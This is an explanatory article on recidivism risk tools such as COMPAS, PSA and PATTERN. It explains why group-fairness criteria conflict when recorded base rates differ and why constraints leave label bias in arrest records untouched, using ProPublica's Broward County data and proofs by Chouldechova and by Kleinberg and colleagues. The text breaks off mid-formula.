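# Recidivism prediction: why group-fairness constraints do not remove base-rate differences in historical data

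## Recidivism scores, base rates and fairness criteria

Recidivism means committing a new offense after an earlier arrest, conviction or release. Not every offense reaches a court, so researchers and agencies usually measure recidivism by rearrest or reconviction. A recidivism risk score estimates a person's chance of being rearrested or reconvicted within a fixed period.

Officials use these scores at most stages of a criminal case. Judges consult them when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Some judges also see them at sentencing, a use that the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted in State v. Loomis (2016). Parole boards weigh them before releasing prisoners, prisons use them to decide who can earn an earlier release, and probation departments use them to decide how closely to supervise someone.

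In the historical data behind recidivism scores, base rates differ by race. Since about 2016, many researchers have proposed making the scores fairer through group-fairness constraints, which require a chosen statistic, such as the rate of false alarms, to be equal across groups. These constraints apply to the predictions or to the decisions that follow from them. The dispute is over what effect, if any, they have on the differences already in the data.

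### How a score is built

A recidivism model is built from a file of past cases. For each person, the file contains features, such as age and number of prior arrests, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model will learn to predict. A typical label is a new arrest within two or three years. An analyst fits the model by running a procedure that searches for the feature weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels. Hardt and Recht (2021) describe this method, called supervised learning, in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. The fitted weights are then used to predict outcomes for new people.

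A common choice of model is logistic regression. It assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of the label, each x is a feature and each b is a weight. Raising the number e to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a new arrest grow when the feature goes up by one.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool, is a simple points system. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the official guide, lists nine factors used to predict a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The designers rounded the odds ratios from a logistic regression to whole points, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019). *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), gives the points used to predict a new arrest. For example, a defendant gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for a pending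 charge and 1 for a prior felony conviction. The total is then converted to a scale from 1 to 6. Other tools use more information about a person's life. COMPAS, a commercial tool, includes employment, family and living situation, according to a comparison of such instruments by the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank.

A score leads to a decision only once somebody sets a cut-off. In the federal prison tool, PATTERN, a cut-off can affect how quickly a prisoner earns credit toward release. PATTERN's label is any rearrest (excluding most traffic offenses) or return to federal custody within three years of release. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) prints the full scoring guide. Under that guide, a 24-year-old man with a moderate criminal history, a high school diploma, no drug problem on file and nothing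 else that affects his score gets 35 points for his age and 16 for his history, then loses 2 for the diploma and 6 for the clean drug file. His total of 43 puts him in the medium band, which runs from 40 to 54. If he completes two prison courses, he loses another 6 points and falls into the low band, where he can earn five extra days of credit toward release for every 30 days of programs. A 45-year-old man with the same file and no courses would score 22.

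People have to choose the cut-off, because the model does not supply it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives it from costs and benefits. If detaining someone costs c and preventing a crime is worth b, a judge who wants the best balance should detain when the risk is at least c/b. The cut-off is therefore 50% for someone who values a prevented crime at twice the cost of a detention. Statistics cannot determine what the ratio should be. The attorney general changed PATTERN's cut-offs for general recidivism in 2022, and the National Institute of Justice credits an adjustment of the cut-offs with reducing the tool's racial impact.

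The records of past cases also lack outcomes for people whom a judge held until trial. They had no chance to be arrested again, so analysts usually leave them out. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this as the problem of selective labels, in which the model must score everybody even though outcomes exist only for people whom a judge released.

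### Fairness criteria from one table

Nearly all the fairness criteria come from a table that compares predictions with recorded outcomes. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses a hypothetical example of 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole.

| | Flagged as high risk | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, new arrest | 300 | 200 | 500 |
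| Women, no new arrest | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Men, new arrest | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Men, no new arrest | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The recorded base rate is the share of a group labeled as having reoffended, which is 50% for women and 67% for men. The table does not include the true base rate, which is the share who did reoffend, whether or not anyone recorded it. The false positive rate is the share of people without a recorded reoffense whom the tool flagged, which is 200 of 500, or 40%, in both groups. The true positive rate is the share of people with a recorded reoffense whom the tool flagged. It is 60% in both groups, and the remaining 40% are false negatives.

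Each criterion requires one or two of these numbers to match across groups. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the person was flagged as high-risk, and Y = 1 means a reoffense was recorded.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged: P(D=1) | 50% | 53% |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate: P(D=1 given Y=0), and true positive rate: P(D=1 given Y=1) | 40% and 60% | 40% and 60% |
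| Equal opportunity | Rate of correct classification among people with the favorable label: P(D=0 given Y=0) | 60% | 60% |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged people with a recorded reoffense: P(Y=1 given D=1) | 60% | 75% |

The hypothetical tool satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, but narrowly misses demographic parity and clearly fails predictive parity. Berk and colleagues created the men's figures by doubling the number of people with a new arrest and changing nothing else, so the whole gap between 60% and 75% comes from the base rate.

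Equal opportunity requires choosing which label is favorable. For recidivism, the natural choice is "no new offense", which makes the criterion equivalent to equal false positive rates across groups.

Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a cut-off, so the table cannot show it. A score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score reoffend at the same recorded rate in each group, that is, when P(Y=1 given score s) is the same in each group for every s. PATTERN is not calibrated across racial groups. The National Institute of Justice found that among men with the same general score, Black men were on average 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have a recorded reoffense, so the score overstated their risk relative to that of white men. The separate scale for violent offenses understated Black men's relative risk by about 5 points.

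These criteria address different concerns. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is closer to predictive parity or calibration. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) based their charge of racial bias against COMPAS on unequal error rates, and the tool's maker cited predictive parity in its defense. Demographic parity has fewer defenders in criminal justice. Berk and colleagues point out that a court could satisfy it by locking up women who pose no danger so that their incarceration rate matches the rate for men.

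An analyst can enforce a fairness criterion before, during or after training. Before training, the analyst can reweight past cases until the base rates match, or recode a random sample of men who failed on parole as successes. During training, the analyst can add a penalty for unequal error rates to the loss function. After training, the analyst can switch some people's flags at random, with probabilities chosen separately for each group so that the error rates match.

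### Where a base-rate difference comes from

In the PATTERN data, which cover 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year, the recorded three-year base rate of recidivism was 50.0% for Black men and 43.2% for white men. Among women, the rate was lower for Black women (26.6%) than for white women (34.2%), so the gaps do not come from a fixed property of a racial group. At least three things could contribute to them.

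Groups may reoffend at different rates because their members live under different conditions. If one group leaves prison to worse housing, fewer jobs and less addiction treatment, more of its members may commit new offenses, and the difference would appear even in perfectly accurate records.

Police and prosecutors may also respond differently to the same behavior. Leaving aside arrests of people who did nothing, the recorded base rate equals the true base rate multiplied by the chance that a person who reoffends is arrested. Suppose 400 people in every 1,000 reoffend in each of two neighborhoods, and police arrest 75% of them in one and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%, and a model trained on those labels will learn a difference in risk that does not exist. This is called label bias, a gap between the recorded outcome and the true one that differs by group. Corbett-Davies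 and Goel write that Black and white people who commit the same offense often face different rates of arrest and conviction, especially for low-level crimes such as minor drug use, and Hardt and Recht note that recorded crime depends on where the police are active.

The justice system's own earlier decisions also affect the recorded outcomes. Someone who is jailed may lose a job and so become more likely to commit a new offense. Supervision puts a person in regular contact with officers, who may notice an offense that would otherwise go unrecorded. Officials also decide whether someone returns to federal custody, which is part of PATTERN's label. Earlier decisions affect the features as well. The PSA adds points for a prior sentence to incarceration, so if judges once jailed one group more readily for the same conduct, more of its members have extra points today. Berk and colleagues likewise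 note that criminal records in general can reflect past unjust treatment by the justice system and other institutions.

All of this appears in the data as a single percentage. The National Institute of Justice acknowledges that it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a difference between groups is genuine or reflects systemic bias. This matters because the remedy depends on the source of the difference.

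### Two meanings of "correct"

To "correct" for a base-rate difference can mean fixing a mistaken estimate of risk or changing the conditions that produce the risk. If a score gives a man a 40% chance of reoffending when his true chance is 25%, because the model learned from arrests in a heavily policed district, the estimate needs correcting. But if his chance really is 40% because he has no work and nowhere settled to live, lowering the score would make it wrong, and his circumstances need to change instead.

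Mitchell and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They separate statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, meaning objectionable social structures that appear even in accurate data. On their account, a perfect measure of crime would remove statistical bias but leave societal bias. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) adds that deciding how the world should look, and so which differences are unjust, requires a moral theory and cannot be settled by statistics.

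Unequal enforcement is a reason to correct the risk estimate, while unequal conditions are a reason to change the conditions themselves. Earlier decisions by the justice system can be a reason to do either. If a past jail term raises a man's estimated risk without making him more likely to reoffend, the estimate is wrong. But if he lost his job because of the jail term and is now more likely to steal, the estimate may be accurate, and the harm is the job loss and its effects on him.

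The claim that group-fairness constraints do not remove base-rate differences in historical data has more than one meaning. One is that the constraints do not repair estimates based on mismeasured outcomes. Most fairness criteria compare predictions with the recorded label, so a model can satisfy them without correcting any errors in that label. Demographic parity does not use the label in its comparison, but the model is still trained on it, and equal flagging rates are not evidence that the risk estimates are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that one cannot generally fix badly measured outcomes by requiring an algorithm to satisfy the popular fairness definitions. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and the claim would need narrowing if a constraint could undo some pattern of label errors.

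Read as a claim about changing conditions, the thesis is that a fairness constraint changes who gets a high-risk flag but not the housing, work and policing behind the base rate. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics and should not be treated as constraints. The most obvious way the thesis could be wrong is if the decisions themselves change the base rate. Whether someone is flagged can determine whether he is jailed, which may affect what he does next and the data used to train the next model. The usual tests of a risk score would miss this effect because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they evaluate decisions as one simultaneous batch, without accounting for what happens over time.

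## COMPAS in Broward County: why the fairness criteria conflict

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Angwin and colleagues opened the article with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanors, and a friend had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS rated Borden's risk of reoffending 8 out of 10 and Prater's 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

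Two cases prove little about a tool that scored thousands of people. The dispute that followed was about error rates across the whole county.

### ProPublica's count

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 pretrial cases. They matched these people to county court records by name and date of birth, following them through April 1, 2016. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, the period used in the tool's manual, and did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date.

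COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as flags because, according to the COMPAS manual, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. The reporters meant to remove everyone without two years of follow-up but missed some. Their final dataset had 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 who were Black and 2,454 who were white.

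| | Flagged (5–10) | Not flagged (1–4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, new arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 |
| Black, no new arrest | 805 | 990 | 1,795 |
| White, new arrest | 505 | 461 | 966 |
| White, no new arrest | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 |

The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, meaning the share of defendants with a new arrest who had received a low COMPAS score, was higher for white defendants (48%) than for Black defendants (28%).

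Differences in age or criminal history explain only part of the racial gap in COMPAS scores. In ProPublica's logistic regression, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score after controlling for criminal history, age, gender, the seriousness of the charge and later recidivism. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

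### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, responded with a critique that defended the tool mainly on the grounds of predictive parity. The same table supports this defense, since 63% of flagged Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of flagged white defendants (505 of 854) had a new arrest. Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

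The company also objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low and so inflated the false positive rate. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16% and 5%, and the relative gap grew from about two to one to about three to one. Chouldechova also found unequal error rates across the range of possible cut-offs.

Northpointe had a stronger case when it complained that ProPublica had neglected the base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites the regression, which adjusts for recidivism, and adds a second argument from likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Here it is the factor by which a higher score multiplies the odds of a new arrest, and it was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher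 score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. A higher score raised the odds more for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with.

ProPublica's better argument was about whose perspective should count. In a separate reply to the company, it quoted the Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman as saying that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still "could be biased" from the defendant's. Among Broward County defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged.

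Chouldechova considers a hypothetical sentencing rule that gives everyone who is flagged the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then the range of the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the maximum were 12 months longer than the minimum, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts. Among defendants with a new arrest, the difference in false negative rates would make the average sentence 2.4 months longer for Black defendants than for white defendants.

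### An error in the two-year file

ProPublica published its data, which became a standard test set for research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported a mistake in the data. The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so anyone scored after April 1, 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one.

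The mistake left 998 extra recidivists in the data and raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Barenstein removed them and recalculated the results by race.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
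| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake does not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, whom the mistake did not affect. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra recidivists had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's central finding therefore holds. Northpointe's defense becomes slightly weaker, since the gap in predictive parity grows from about 4 percentage points to 6, and close to half of all flagged defendants had no new arrest. Northpointe used the same file for its critique and did not notice the problem either.

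### Chouldechova's identity

ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated their main figures correctly from the same table. Chouldechova showed why the two findings occur together, using an equation that links the base rate to the error rates. Here, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest, FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate. For a group of N people, p is the recorded base rate.

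1. In this group, pN people have a new arrest. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so the number of correct flags is (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. The other (1 − p)N people have no new arrest. The tool flags a share FPR of them, so the number of false flags is FPR × (1 − p)N.
3. PPV is the number of correct flags divided by all flags. The ratio of false flags to correct flags is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV.
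4. Putting the counts from the first two steps into that ratio gives FPR × (1 − p) / [(1 − FNR) × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV. The N cancels.
5. Multiplying both sides by (1 − FNR) × p/(1 − p) leaves the false positive rate alone on the left:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the base rate expressed as odds. With the original Broward figures, unrounded until the end, the equation gives:

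- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

These are the false positive rates that ProPublica published. The match is not evidence for or against COMPAS, because the equation follows from the definitions and would hold for any tool and any table of counts. The equation does mean that the three factors cannot vary freely. If PPV is the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates and the false negative rates cannot both be equal.

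The equation can also be used to estimate how much of the gap comes from the base rates. Suppose COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% for both races, which are the values for all 7,214 defendants. Only p/(1 − p) would then differ. The false positive rate would be 41.8% for Black defendants and 25.6% for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points. The real gap was 21 points, so the difference in base rates accounts for about three quarters of it.

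That share depends somewhat on the PPV and false negative rate assumed for both groups. Using the white defendants' values gives a gap of 15 points between the false positive rates, and using the Black defendants' values gives 17. The ratio between the two false positive rates is 1.63 whichever values are used, compared with 1.91 in the real data. Barenstein's corrected counts raise the 1.63 to 1.73, because removing the extra recidivists makes the gap in base rates a little larger in relative terms.

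The lower false negative rate for Black defendants accounts for most of the difference between the real ratio and 1.63. That lower rate is itself partly a result of the base rates, so it would be a mistake to call the remaining quarter "bias". When everyone faces the same cut-off, a group with more high scores will usually have more of its members above it, both among those who go on to have a new arrest and among those who do not. Chouldechova therefore expects the group with the higher base rate to have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate in general.

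Chouldechova calculates that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate while keeping predictive parity, with PPV at 59% for both groups, would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest. The alternative is to give up predictive parity and equalize both error rates, for instance with a separate cut-off for each race.

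### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's equation applies to a flag, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that a better score, used without any cut-off, would not avoid the conflict either. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, had downloaded the Broward data with two colleagues. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told the reporters of ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*.

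They consider a score between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability, and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in either group who receive a score of v, a share v has a new arrest. This is stricter than requiring equal rates across groups, because the score must also match the rate.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
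- **Balance for the positive class.** People with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores without a cut-off. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof mostly uses addition. In one group of N people, μ are arrested again. If the scores are calibrated, 30 of every 100 people with a score of 0.3 are arrested again, and those 100 scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the whole group's scores add up to μ.

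Now let x be the average score of people with no new arrest and y the average score of people with one. The total can also be written as (N − μ)x + μy, which gives

(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Dividing by N and rearranging, with p = μ/N as the base rate, turns this into

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and there is no conflict. If the base rates differ, the equations describe different lines that meet only at y = 1 and x = 0. That point represents perfect prediction, where everyone who will have a new arrest has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

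Suppose a calibrated score gave people with a new arrest an average of 0.60 in both groups. At Broward's base rates, the equation then fixes the average for people without a new arrest at 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants. A designer could close that gap only by giving up calibration or the equal averages for people with a new arrest.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Equal base rates make a fair and informative score possible but don't guarantee one, because a score that gives everybody the same number would also meet all three conditions and be useless to a judge. COMPAS does not meet the other exception, perfect prediction, since it misclassified about 35% of the defendants in ProPublica's file. The theorem covers any way of assigning probabilities, so it would still apply if a judge's own estimates replaced the software.

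Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. Chouldechova finds, however, that letting PPV differ between the groups by even 5 percentage points allows a wide range of possible error rates. Making both error rates the same for the two races would require a larger difference. In that case, if PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants, the original base rates would put it at about 70% for Black defendants.

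Other pairs of criteria run into the same obstacle. One such pair is demographic parity and equalized odds. The share of a group that the tool flags is

FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR is the true positive rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their shares can match only when TPR equals FPR. The tool would then flag people who reoffend no more often than people who do not, which is no better than drawing names at random. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a graphical method. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations to every finite list of criteria.

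By the end of 2016, ProPublica had reported that four groups of researchers, working separately, had found the same conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates. Officials in Broward County said they had not changed how they used the scores.

### What the proofs take as given

All of these results start from a set of recorded labels. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they take the labels as given "regardless of where they came from". This makes their theorem very general, but it also means that the theorem cannot show whether a base rate is correct.

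Chouldechova's equation holds exactly both in ProPublica's faulty file, where the base rates are 51% and 39%, and in Barenstein's corrected version, where they are 43% and 30%. Checking the equation therefore could not have revealed the 998 extra recidivists in ProPublica's file.

Label bias would go unnoticed in the same way. If 60% of each group in Broward County had actually reoffended, and police had arrested 86% of the Black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones, the records would show reoffending rates of roughly 51% and 39%, as ProPublica's file does. An imperfect score could satisfy all three of the theorem's conditions when measured against actual reoffending, because the true base rates would be equal, but not when measured against the arrest records.

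In her closing discussion, Chouldechova warns that fairness tests may mislead if offenders in one group are more likely to be caught. She cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use causal inference to argue that the COMPAS dataset contains racial bias and that models such as COMPAS make it worse. If they are right, the fairness criteria still conflict mathematically in the Broward records, but some of the base-rate gap that causes the conflict comes from how those records were produced.

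## Race-specific thresholds in Broward County: what a constraint changes

Because recorded base rates differ by race in Broward County, a court that wants equal error rates (equalized odds) has to give up predictive parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes post-processing, a way to impose equalized odds on a finished score without changing the model. The analyst changes only the rule that turns scores into flags. The new rule uses each defendant's score and group. To design it, the analyst needs past records that show how scores relate to recorded outcomes in each group.

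### Equal error rates from a finished score

The simplest version adjusts flags that a tool has already assigned. In ProPublica's original file, COMPAS had a false positive rate of 45% and a true positive rate of 72% for Black defendants, compared with 23% and 52% for white defendants. Canceling some of a group's flags at random lowers both of its rates, and adding flags at random raises both. If the county canceled 14.5% of the flags on Black defendants and flagged 19.4% of unflagged white defendants, both groups would have a false positive rate of 38% and a true positive rate of 62%.

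| | COMPAS flags | Flags after the adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, new arrest | 1,369 | 1,170 | 1,901 |
| Black, no new arrest | 805 | 688 | 1,795 |
| White, new arrest | 505 | 595 | 966 |
| White, no new arrest | 349 | 570 | 1,488 |

No other rule based only on the flag and the defendant's race meets equalized odds with fewer errors. Even so, the adjustment increases errors by about a tenth, from 2,147 to roughly 2,360. It removes the flag from 117 Black defendants who had no new arrest and 199 who did, and it newly flags 221 white defendants who had no new arrest. After the adjustment, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 51% of flagged white defendants have a new arrest, so the flag no longer meets predictive parity.

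An analyst who has the full score, rather than only a flag, can move the cut-off. Each cut-off produces a false positive rate and a true positive rate, which the analyst can plot as a point on the horizontal and vertical axes. A strict cut-off, which flags almost nobody, gives a point near the bottom left, and a lenient one gives a point near the top right. Together the points form the ROC curve, and each group has its own. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. If the two curves cross at a useful point, a fixed cut-off for each group is enough.

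Often the curves do not cross, or they cross only where the tool flags nearly everybody or hardly anybody. Hardt and colleagues then add randomness. Within a group, the tool flags everyone above an upper cut-off, nobody below a lower one, and selects at random from the people in between. This lets a group reach points below its own curve, but never above it. The best shared point therefore lies on whichever curve is lower, and the group whose outcomes are easier to predict gets worse predictions than the score allows.

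Equal opportunity equalizes only one of the two error rates across groups, so it doesn't require randomized decisions. Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, using a hypothetical lender who profits when at least 82% of borrowers repay. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cut-off for all races, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with demographic parity.

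The lottery also disadvantages some individuals. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) explains that people in one group cannot get the random odds offered to the other. In the Broward adjustment above, a white defendant with a low COMPAS score has a 19% chance of being flagged, while a Black defendant with the same score has no chance of being flagged.

### The 2017 experiment

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated the drawbacks of imposing fairness constraints in Broward County. They took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and used a new violent arrest within two years as the label. They trained their own model on every available feature except race. It ranked a random person with a new violent arrest above a random person without one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the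 COMPAS violence score.

Every rule in the experiment had to detain 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rates medium or high. A rule with one cut-off for everybody detained 39% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no new violent arrest, it detained 31% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The researchers then imposed three constraints in turn: demographic parity, equal false positive rates, and demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions. They did not test full equalized odds. For each constraint, they looked for the rule that prevented as much violent crime as possible.

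They also proved that the best rule always detains everyone above a risk cut-off, and that the cut-off depends on the group under demographic parity or equal false positive rates. The reasoning for false positive rates is roughly this. Suppose a rule detains 100 people with a 20% risk and releases 200 people from the same group with a 60% risk. Of the 100 it detains, 80 would not have reoffended. Detaining the other 200 instead would also hold 80 people who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate would not change, but it would prevent 120 violent crimes rather than 20. That is 100 more crimes prevented for 100 more detentions, which is a gain whenever a violent crime does more harm than a detention. Any rule that detains low-risk people while releasing higher-risk people in the same group can be improved in this way until it becomes a cut-off. The groups then need different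 cut-offs, because a shared one gives the unequal false positive rates of 31% and 14%.

| Constraint | Detainees who were low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here describes people whom the single cut-off would release, and the increase in crime is also relative to that cut-off. The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data, with 70% used to fit the model and cut-offs and 30% to measure the results. Out of every 1,000 defendants, demographic parity would detain about 51 whom the single cut-off would release, and release 51 riskier people in their place.

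The 2017 paper does not report the fitted cut-offs, but Corbett-Davies and Goel give a set for the same county. They assume society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes the best single cut-off 25%. Equal false positive rates require a cut-off of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants, and demographic parity requires 16% and 31%. (Their text reverses the two groups' figures, which contradicts the next sentence, where white defendants face the overly strict cut-off.) Under either constraint, the county would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

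All these estimates depend on arrest records. The 9% increase in violent crime is estimated from arrests, and a "low-risk" detainee is someone with a low estimated risk of arrest. A white man might have a 20% risk of a new violent arrest and a Black man a 25% risk. If police arrested 64% of white reoffenders and 80% of Black reoffenders, both men would have the same 31% risk of reoffending. Detaining the white man instead of the Black man would then raise the estimate of violent crime without raising the actual risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that arrests are an imperfect proxy, though they think the problem is smaller for violent crime than for minor offenses. Their percentages are therefore best read as the harm a constraint would do if the arrest records were accurate.

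### The label column stays the same

The recorded base rate, P(Y=1 given A), depends only on the label Y and the group A, not on the flag D. Changing the rule for D moves people between the flagged and unflagged columns of the table but does not change any row's total. So the recorded base rates in ProPublica's file are still 51% and 39% after the equalized-odds adjustment.

The same is true when the analyst adds a penalty during training. The penalty changes how the model maps features to scores, but the model still learns from the same labels. Recoding cases before training is a partial exception, because it edits the training copy of the labels. But if the analyst picks the cases at random to reach a target rate, the edits contain no information about which original labels were wrong.

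Errors in the label also affect any criterion that compares error rates. In the earlier example, two neighborhoods each have 400 reoffenders in every 1,000 people, but police arrest 75% of them in one and 50% in the other. Suppose a tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in both places, so its true error rates are equal. Suppose also that police are as likely to catch a flagged reoffender as an unflagged one.

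In the heavily policed neighborhood, 700 people have no recorded reoffense, of whom 600 did not reoffend and 100 reoffended but were not caught. The tool flagged 120 of the 600 and 60 of the 100, so its recorded false positive rate is 180 out of 700, or 26%. In the other neighborhood, 800 people have no recorded reoffense, including 200 uncaught reoffenders. The tool flagged 240 of the 800, or 30%. An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that the tool is unfair to the less policed neighborhood, but equalizing the recorded rates would make the true rates unequal. Under some other patterns of label error, a constraint on the decisions happens to offset the error, but the constraint cannot be used to tell which pattern is present.

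Hardt and colleagues prove a related limit on their own method. They construct two imaginary populations. In the first, the best score combines a person's record with group membership, or with a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In the second, the best score uses only something like income, which predicts the outcome directly and happens to differ between groups. Many people would call the first score profiling and object less to the second. But group, score and outcome have exactly the same joint distribution in both populations, so no test that uses only those three variables can tell the scores apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend their criterion as a way to find problems that need further scrutiny, not as proof that a score is fair. They also warn that the measurement of the outcome may be biased.

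### Demographic parity

Demographic parity compares detention rates without using the label, so missed arrests cannot distort the comparison. The label still affects which members of each group are detained. In the 2017 experiment, the best rule under demographic parity detains the people in each group whom a model trained on arrests ranks as riskiest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an earlier proposal with the same limitation. It replaces each person's score with a percentile within their group, so a Black defendant who scores higher than 90% of Black defendants gets the same new score as a white defendant who scores higher than 90% of white defendants. This removes the average difference between the groups but does not change anyone's rank within a group. If police patrol one Black neighborhood more heavily than another, its residents may have more recorded arrests for the same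 conduct, and the percentiles will still rank them as riskier than other Black defendants.

Demographic parity also does not require the ranking to be accurate. Hardt and colleagues note that a decision-maker could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as they selected the same percentage of each. When base rates truly differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that flags exactly the people who will reoffend, while equalized odds always allows it.

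### Why accurate scores can have unequal error rates

Chouldechova's identity ties the false positive rate to the base rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a broader point, which is that error rates depend on the whole distribution of risk in a group. If a score states each person's true risk r, then

false positive rate = (sum of 1 − r over flagged people) / (sum of 1 − r over everyone)

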